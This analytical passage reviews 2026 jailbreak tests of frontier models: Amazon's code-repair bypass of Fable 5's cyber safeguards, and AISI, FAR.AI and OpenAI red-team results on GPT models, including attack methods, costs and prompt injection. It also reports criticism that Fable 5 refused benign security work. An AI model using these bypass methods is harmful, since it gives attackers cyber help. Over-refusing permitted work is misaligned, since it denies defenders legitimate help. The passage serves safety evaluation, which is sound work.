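Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down and cited a national security threat without explaining it.

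The written order arrived between 5 and 6 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both versions down for everyone that night. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

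### Why officials treated the bypass as a threat

According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the government's concern. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials. CyberScoop reported the basic argument that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

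Anthropic's response also seems to have contributed to the government's order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Willison quoted a later press report in which a similar source said the solution might come down to an "attitude fix".

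Anthropic and the US government were already on bad terms. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that officials had clashed with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The officials' worry about the bypass may have been sincere, but they might have simply called a different company and given it a deadline to fix the same problem. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how serious the technical finding was.

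Amazon has said little in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. ITPro reported that Amazon had first taken its findings to Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with officials about advanced models in general.

### Could the bypass have helped an attacker?

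Anthropic argues that the bypass could not have helped much, because other models could do the same. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US institute, tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and Anthropic gives no figures to support it.

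Moussouris went further and denied that the safeguards had failed at all. She argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that Fable 5 did this. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company wasn't paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

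Other specialists agreed with her conclusion. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits but not uniquely good. But Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence about what security work requires than about the bypass.

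Kahn points out the other side of her argument. A model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find vulnerabilities in someone else's code. The comparison with weaker models answers this concern well for the code Amazon used, but less completely for the technique itself. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, and an easy target can't show how much a bypass unlocks. Finding out would require trying the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

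#### The claims on social media

In addition to Amazon's finding, a researcher claimed on social media to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. It added that the classifiers are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's own refusals doesn't switch them off.

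The first part of the company's reply is plausible, because users can easily mistake which model wrote an answer when flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. But the company is judging its own product, and the dispute remains unresolved.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports a test by 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks. Eleven jailbreaks already in its collection worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. If these counts are right, Fable 5 was a large improvement, but anyone with 0DIN's collection could still bypass its safeguards. The counts don't show how dangerous the answers were, and 0DIN has an interest in the value of its collection.

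### What "no universal jailbreak" had claimed

Amazon's report didn't contradict the claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak. A technique that gets a model to repair flawed code doesn't also get it to help with ransomware or attacks on power grids, and nobody involved appears to have said that it did. Before launch, Anthropic had reported narrow jailbreaks and said it expected more. AISI's attack, described in the system card on 9 June, looks more serious than Amazon's because it drew answers to openly offensive questions and sometimes several malicious steps.

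Officials who read the system card closely would therefore have learned little from Amazon that should have changed their minds. Testers find narrow jailbreaks in practically every model, so finding one more probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, in Kaur's terms. How quickly and easily the researchers succeeded may provide some evidence.

The government's position makes more sense as a judgement about the stakes. Someone who believes that the full abilities of Mythos would be disastrous in the wrong hands may want to suspend access even on weak evidence. But the stakes were the same on 9 June, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic replied that a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to every company.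 That is probably right, given how the other models in these tests have fared, though the administration didn't propose applying the rule to weaker models.

Anthropic's wording also invited more confidence than its results supported. In the system card's summary, Anthropic calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but doesn't specify whether it means for one task or for all of them. The description was fair for a universal jailbreak or a complete long attack, but not for single questions, where AISI had needed only hours to break the safeguards. The card's prediction that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts is ambiguous in the same way.

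On 12 June, Anthropic said it had received no report of a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This statement is hard to reconcile with AISI's malicious steps or Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit, unless Anthropic was counting only actual damage as harmful or only jailbreaks reported since the launch.

The tests may not have covered the kind of bypass that alarmed the government. Bounty hunters had to complete offensive tasks, whereas Amazon's researchers made a defensive request. A participant who had persuaded the model to repair some flawed code would probably have earned nothing, because that wasn't one of the tasks. A hundred thousand attempts could therefore produce almost no successes even if this kind of bypass was easy to find.

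"Universal" may also be the wrong threshold for cyberattacks. It suits biological weapons, where a novice needs help with many steps. A skilled cyberattacker may need help with only one step, and exploiting a single unknown flaw in widely used software can do great damage. Anthropic concedes this in its later draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which allows a higher rating when one output is severe enough. It defends the threshold by arguing that an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks has to put effort into finding a new one for each task, and that monitoring gives the company a chance to catch the attacker. It required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 partly for this purpose.

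### The margin of blocked harmless requests

Anthropic calls the bypass minor because its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. The company sets them this way deliberately, since no classifier separates harmful requests perfectly from harmless ones, and it calls this band of blocked requests a *safety margin*. A slight disguise may get a request in the margin past the classifiers, but a dangerous request is further from the boundary between blocked and allowed requests and needs a much better disguise. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier release.

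The open letter says the protections were so strict that they became a joke among security professionals on launch day. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security.

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block. It intends to block uses that mainly help attackers, such as ransomware, uses that professionals and criminals share, such as developing exploits, and searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Searching for vulnerabilities that those models can find counts as low-risk, and fixing simple or known ones counts as benign. Many low-risk requests and some benign ones fall into the margin.

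Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs to these last two groups. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Exploit development is on the list of things to block, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The safeguards therefore let through a type of task they were meant to stop, although Haiku 4.5 would have given an attacker the same help.

Breaching the margin therefore doesn't prove that the safeguards failed. The refusal also partly created the "bypass", because there would have been no refusal to get around if Fable 5 had reviewed the code.

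However, the margin protects against more dangerous requests only if the trick that crosses it fails on them. This has to be tested, because rewording that presents an attack as a repair job might also disguise something worse. An attacker can also build a harmful result from pieces that each look harmless, as Anthropic's own attack program did. The company published its detailed list only after the dispute, so in June outsiders had no agreed boundary for judging whether the bypass had stayed inside the margin.

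### What "over 99%" covers

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure applies to only one jailbreak technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases there were or how they varied, so the figure may not cover variants of that technique either. If the cases were close copies of Amazon's requests, this was a static test of an attack the classifier had been trained to recognise, and a high score would be expected. CAISI may have tested the new safeguards more thoroughly, but Anthropic reports only CAISI's overall opinion.

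Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could identify the same vulnerabilities. The repair may therefore change which model helps the user more than whether the user gets help. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding abilities that only its strongest model has, but it is a much smaller achievement than "99 percent blocked" suggests.

But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure is evidence against the first prediction, at least for the exact technique, but its admission about harmless requests supports the second. CyberScoop also expected the restrictions to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

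### After the return

Anthropic has since relaxed some of the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60 percent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it now lets people use the model to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic permitted most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a trick to obtain.

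These changes may well be sensible, but the tests from before June can't show how strong the newer safeguards are, because the model, the classifiers and the boundary between allowed and forbidden uses have all changed since.

On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that experts were still trying. Outside groups, including the research organisation FAR.AI, have also tested the model. As of early October 2026, there seems to have been no public report of a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 or 5.1. This is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers can now report jailbreaks directly to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, and an attacker who found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

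## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: different red teams, different results

In the summer of 2026, two outside groups looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got opposite results. AISI, the UK institute that had also attacked Claude Fable 5, found some in every round of testing that OpenAI reported at launch. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tried 1,500 attacks a few days after the launch and found none. Both results are probably accurate, since AISI could watch the safeguards at work and attack again after each repair, while FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks from the outside.

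### Six hours on GPT-5.5

The two groups had also disagreed about the previous model, GPT-5.5. AISI tested it in April 2026 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every request OpenAI had flagged as malicious cyber activity, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

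FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks or for any of the four kinds of weapon it asked about. This is the closest thing to an independent test of the repaired safeguards. But FAR.AI used its own attacks, so its result doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak, or a variant of it, would still have worked.

### Three searches for a way into GPT-5.6 Sol

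*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new model's safeguards as OpenAI's most robust to date. OpenAI published it on 26 June, when a limited preview of the model began, and followed with a general release on 9 July.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a second model, the safety reasoner, decides whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules and blocks it if so. OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer for a further check. On difficult test cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases but only 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. Ordinary traffic is easier to monitor, but an attacker will look for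 the difficult cases.

#### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI used attack programs to search for universal jailbreaks. The programs used several methods, including reinforcement learning, and ran for more than 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of about 80 years on one Nvidia A100 chip.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. With blocking on, Sol solved 10.0 percent under the jailbreak. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and Sol then solved none under the same attack.

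The drop from 83 to 10 percent is good evidence that the safeguards were working, since the attack had been developed to get past them. The drop from 10 percent to zero is weaker evidence, because it covers a single attack that OpenAI had already studied, and fixes for one attack often fail against variants of it. OpenAI doesn't report what a second search of the same size would have found.

#### The institute's rounds

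AISI attacked the system in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after each report. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks "in all rounds thus far". Some let the model carry out long tasks to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's account omits the numbers of rounds and jailbreaks and the exact times, but a company has little reason to exaggerate findings against its own product.

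Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many there were.

#### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe FAR.AI's test in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote their own versions because companies tend to patch the exact wording of well-known prompts. The techniques include role-play, false claims of authority and encodings. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

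FAR.AI tested each attack in three stages. It first tried the attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If the attack worked on at least half the requests in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests there, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 of those 72 requests (75 percent). The first stage alone took 60,000 trials per model.

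| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of these attacks share techniques, so they do not represent hundreds of separate weaknesses.

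The tester matters a lot even when the techniques stay the same, as the two middle columns show. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model, and most of the skill lay in choosing techniques that usually work.

The three searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol differed in almost every respect:

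| | OpenAI's automated search | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer's own system | The safety reasoner's thinking, exact policy wording and live classifier results | Ordinary paid access for programmers |
| Method | Attack programs that search and learn | Repeated rounds of attack and repair | Fixed combinations of mostly public techniques |
| Effort | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Often hours per jailbreak, total not stated | 1,500 attacks, at least 60,000 trials |
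| Success criterion | Share of CyberGym tasks completed despite the safeguards | Works across cyber requests, exact threshold not stated | Works on at least 75% of 72 requests in one domain |
| Version tested | Before launch, with and without later repairs | Successive versions before launch | Public version, week of 13 July |
| Result | Best attack fell from 10% to 0% after repairs | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

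### Why the results differ

#### Repairs between the tests

FAR.AI tested Sol after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses AISI reported. The last fixes may have removed every universal jailbreak that either group could have found. That is unlikely, because AISI had found new jailbreaks after each earlier set of fixes and expected to find more. Only another round of testing on the public version could settle the question. OpenAI said it would continue testing the model with AISI.

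#### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI left out all adaptive attacks, which it calls "dynamic", including AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

This explains much of the disagreement. Nasr and colleagues had found the same pattern when they retested published defences, and it also fits the results for GPT-5.5. AISI's jailbreak worked on every flagged request, so it would have met FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold on those requests. A looser definition of "universal" therefore can't explain the disagreement over GPT-5.5, although repairs still might.

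For GPT-5.6, the definition of a universal jailbreak may matter more. OpenAI told its private testers that a universal jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on "multiple examples", and then tried the promising ones on longer tasks. If AISI used a similar rule, some of its jailbreaks might have fallen short of 54 requests out of 72. But AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model uses tools, while FAR.AI tested only answers in a chat, so a jailbreak could pass either test and fail the other.

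#### How much FAR.AI's clean result covers

Grok and Gemini serve as positive controls, in Kaur's sense of systems with a known flaw, for interpreting the two clean results. They show that FAR.AI's test can detect weak safeguards, but not how often it would detect a rare flaw in strong ones.

By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks means, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 0.3 percent of all possible combinations are universal. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the result is consistent with as many as 300,000 combinations working on Sol. The expert's 500 failures are a reason to expect far fewer, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a limit.

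Judging errors probably played a smaller part. FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. In a check against human labels, this method wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of harmful ones, though only 11.4 percent in cybersecurity. A cyber jailbreak would therefore have needed to work on about 85 percent of requests to score 75 percent. That is stricter than FAR.AI intended, but a jailbreak that works on every request should still have passed.

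The error matters more in biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes. If it missed the same share for every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored 67 percent and failed the test. The misses can't be that uniform, because the expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an earlier model. But the misses still make the lack of any for Grok 4.5 weaker evidence of improvement. The miss rates are also based only on answers by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the human check confirmed no successes against the other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

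### Does the institute's access exaggerate the danger?

AISI could read the safety reasoner's thinking, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. OpenAI points out that a real attacker would not have this feedback. It makes the same point about the private testers, who could search for weaknesses "far more systematically" than they could have with ordinary access to the product.

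A tester who can read the safety reasoner's thinking has a considerable advantage over an outside attacker. The tester can see which part of the request caused the block, change only that part and check whether the verdict changes. An outsider sees that an answer has stopped, but not which safeguard stopped it or why. They learn much less from each attempt, so they would probably need more attempts to make the same progress. Each failure would also add to the evidence against their account, since OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and may restrict or ban them.

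So "within hours" likely underestimates how long an ordinary attacker would need, but nobody knows by how much. To measure the gap, AISI would have to give equally skilled teams the same version of the model and give only some of them the extra information. None of the published tests did this.

Privileged access mainly affects how quickly someone finds a jailbreak, since using one that has already been found presumably takes no special access. Testing with an informed attacker, as Nasr and colleagues did, also accounts for leaks and for outsiders who work out the rules by trial and error.

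OpenAI also argues, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that jailbreaks for single tasks are less worrying. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, too many to find a new jailbreak for each. This is a good reason to worry less about one harmful answer, but it doesn't apply to all of AISI's findings, because some of the institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks. OpenAI itself gives the highest priority to blocking jailbreaks of that kind.

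AISI's results are therefore good evidence that a skilled, well-informed team could defeat the safeguards in the versions it tested, and FAR.AI's result is equally useful evidence that someone trying familiar techniques against the public version would usually fail. Most would-be attackers are probably more like the person trying familiar techniques, but the few with time and expertise could do the most damage.

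FAR.AI's test also can't rank the strongest models. It gave Fable 5 and Sol the same score, but AISI found complete universal jailbreaks for Sol and had only partial success on longer tasks with Fable 5. AISI had little time with Fable 5, so its results don't establish which model has the better safeguards either.

### What a price of $58 measures

FAR.AI also expressed its results in dollars, to estimate how much searching an attacker would have to do before finding a jailbreak that works. A count of jailbreaks is harder to interpret because it depends on how many attacks the testers try. If the cost is high enough, some attackers will give up or move to another model. FAR.AI compares companies mainly because attackers can switch, so strict safeguards on one model do less good if a similar model is easy to break.

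FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the cost of its random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such an average poorly reflects a real attacker's costs, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and gains little from near-copies of it.

They therefore also modelled someone who tries random attacks one at a time. This attacker tests each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. The expected cost is approximately the price of one query, times the number of queries per attack, times the number of attacks the attacker must try. They correct this estimate upward if the successful attacks are close variants of one another.

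These choices greatly affect the estimated cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at $24, which appears to be a simple average. In the technical report, an attacker who screens attacks first would spend $206, and one who tests every attack in full would spend $954. The four models stayed in the same order when FAR.AI varied its other assumptions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

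The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information in every domain. This is hard to reconcile with the report, where $58 refers to a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Neither the random nor the expert-guided search found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

#### Why $14,200 is only a lower bound

FAR.AI had no successes to divide by for Sol and Fable 5, so it used the rule of three, which replaces the zero with about three, the largest number of successes reasonably compatible with finding none. This gave a cost of $14,200. Since three is the most favourable assumption for the attacker, the true expected cost of this search should be at least that high. If no combination works, the search would never succeed.

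The figure depends more on the size of FAR.AI's search than on the strength of either model. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change to the safeguards. The bound is the same $14,200 for biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing.

The bound also applies only to random combinations of FAR.AI's techniques. AISI needed six hours to break an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and even at $500 an hour, that labour would cost $3,000. The comparison is rough because it leaves out AISI's privileged access, computing costs and staff experience. Still, an expert with another method may need much less than $14,200 to break a model that random search fails to break.

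FAR.AI's prices also leave out wages and the risk of losing an account, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They depend on what a company charges for its model, too. If a company halved its prices and changed nothing else, its safeguards would appear half as expensive to break.

The price also doesn't show what the attacker gets for the money. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Its researchers argue that jailbreaks no longer make capable models perform much worse, and OpenAI's CyberGym result supports this for one jailbreak on Sol. FAR.AI's test didn't measure whether a novice could carry out what Grok or Gemini wrote.

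### Are universal jailbreaks taking longer to find?

Measuring the hours experts spend avoids some of these problems, since hours don't depend on a company's prices. If the same team took longer to break each successive model, that would be good evidence of progress.

The 2026 results don't show a clear increase in the time AISI needed. It took six hours for GPT-5.5 in April and often "hours" for GPT-5.6 in the following months, even though OpenAI had added new classifiers and said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. Without exact times for GPT-5.6, the results can't show a moderate rise or fall. AISI's times on Fable 5 don't help, because the institute warned against treating them as a measure of strength.

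Hours are also hard to compare between models because testers learn. OpenAI says its private red teams build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. If AISI's testers could reuse some of what they learned from GPT-5.5, taking the same time on GPT-5.6 could mean that the safeguards had improved as fast as the testers. A team new to both models would give a better comparison, though it would probably take longer on each.

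The longer-term improvement is easier to see. Anthropic reported that before it introduced classifiers, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Most people would struggle with a task that takes specialists hours, even when those specialists have help that outsiders lack. But hours of work is still less than the "considerable time and effort" that OpenAI wants attackers to need, at least for testers with AISI's access.

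### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, based on internal and external testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

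The choice of prompts may account for part of this improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that attack programs wrote specifically to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects those models to score lower. If it chose the prompts behind the 59 percent in the same way, the comparison favoured Astra. To see whether Astra had learned to resist more than familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed set from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. Astra had high refusal rates on these tests.

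A second test in the system card used adaptive, multi-turn attackers. Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget, which is a much better measure of how it would hold up against a persistent attacker than an average over single attempts. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those it had used in training, and this is stronger evidence of progress than the first test's result.

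Both tests examined the model without the classifiers that protect the finished product. They are useful for measuring refusal training, but their results can't be compared directly with those of AISI's attacks on Sol's full set of safeguards. An attacker who defeats the model may still have to get past a classifier, and good refusals don't show how long the complete system would withstand AISI's testers.

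OpenAI also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked, and ran new searches with its latest attack programs. One of these, GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of GPT-Red's attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23 percent for the earlier model. But OpenAI had used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so a high score was likely. The figure is also an average per query. If each attempt independently had a 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

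## Who does the testing: public exercises, hired experts and government institutes

AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that FAR.AI missed, probably because AISI had better access and adapted its attacks. Testers also differ in what they know, which languages they speak and what they are instructed to look for. Security engineers may be able to imitate a hacker fairly well, but they are poor substitutes for a teenager doing homework or a patient asking for advice in Tamil. Since 2023, several organisers have tried to narrow this gap between testers and users by opening red teaming to the public.

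### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The best-known public exercise is the contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, ran it with AI Village, which hosts the conference's AI events. According to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations with models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states so that the testers would not all be conference regulars.

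The organisers gave each participant 50 minutes and a randomly chosen model, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). Participants faced 21 challenges, laid out like a board from the quiz show Jeopardy. KQED reported that getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points, while getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50. Another task was to make the model claim a qualification it could not have, such as a therapist's licence.

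CyberScoop reported that the contest revealed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. It also described a tester from Oklahoma who used his session to pursue a question raised by his state's law. The organisers' main argument for public testing is that people like him ask questions that a company's staff in California might never think of. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that such events bring in more varied perspectives than a typical professional red team.

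The organisers at Humane Intelligence called their findings preliminary. They said that public red teaming could not replace other measures, and pointed out that their contest had covered only text (*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety*, 2024).

The format had other limits. Conversations averaged about nine messages, so failures that build up over a long exchange had little chance to appear. The scoring gave participants a reason to look for bias before false historical claims, regardless of which was more common. The tasks that journalists described covered falsehoods, prejudice and private data, so a model that handled them all perfectly might still have helped someone make a weapon.

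### Later public exercises

Organisers have since tried narrower designs. The table shows how much they vary.

| Exercise | Testers | Target | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 people | Models from eight developers | 21 challenges, including false claims and bias |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 people | OLMo, one open model | Find flaws that the model's documentation missed |
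| US public exercise, autumn 2024 | 457 people enrolled online | Three models | Draw out harmful food advice, travel errors and film spoilers |
| CAMLIS conference, October 2024 | Two teams drawn from the 30 top scorers in the US exercise | Office software from four owners | Produce failures in six categories of risk |
| Singapore, late 2024 | People from nine countries | Large language models | Find cultural bias in nine languages |

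The 2024 contest at DEF CON changed what counted as success. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), participants earned cash by showing that OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, needed to tell the public something new about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. One strange answer is weak support for such a claim, so this rule favoured people who could demonstrate a pattern. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* describes the greater rigour as an improvement. One of CSET's own research fellows won the grand prize for the best single submission and wrote about it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

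Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the other three exercises, all of which Humane Intelligence helped to organise. They wanted to correct several weaknesses of in-house red teams: the testers know too much about the system, use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users', and are too similar to one another. The US exercise, held with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any adult resident.

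Open enrolment does not by itself produce a representative sample of users. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, lawyers and policymakers, among others, and the minimum age of 18 excluded younger chatbot users. People who volunteer to attack a chatbot are probably more interested in technology than most of its users.

#### Testing in other languages

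The Singapore exercise covered languages and cultures that the American events had largely left out. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing still takes place in English and that most company red-teamers have little expertise in languages, cultures, history or law. Kennedy and colleagues call the Singapore event the first multilingual and multicultural red-teaming exercise focused on Asia-Pacific. Its testers worked online and in person, and Singapore's government is using the data to build new tests.

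A model can fail unnoticed in a language its testers don't speak, so the reasoning behind the exercises is sound. The evidence that they find what English-speaking experts miss is much weaker. Kennedy and colleagues give no success rates and list no failures. None of the five exercises compared what a public team and an expert team found when given the same model and tasks. Several co-authors work for the organisations that ran the events, so the paper's conclusion that the approach works and can spread to other countries needs outside confirmation.

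### How instructions change the result

There is better evidence for the effect of instructions. Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 survey that asked whether red teaming was "security theater", has since tested one part of that criticism experimentally. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and defined every category within it. Testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

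The group then took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to attack five open-weight models. It made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results.

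Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 percent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they left it undefined. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones. More precise instructions could also lower the success rate. Against GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions asked only for "physical harm", but 5.3 percent when they named a particular poison. The researchers think the explicit request triggered the model's refusals.

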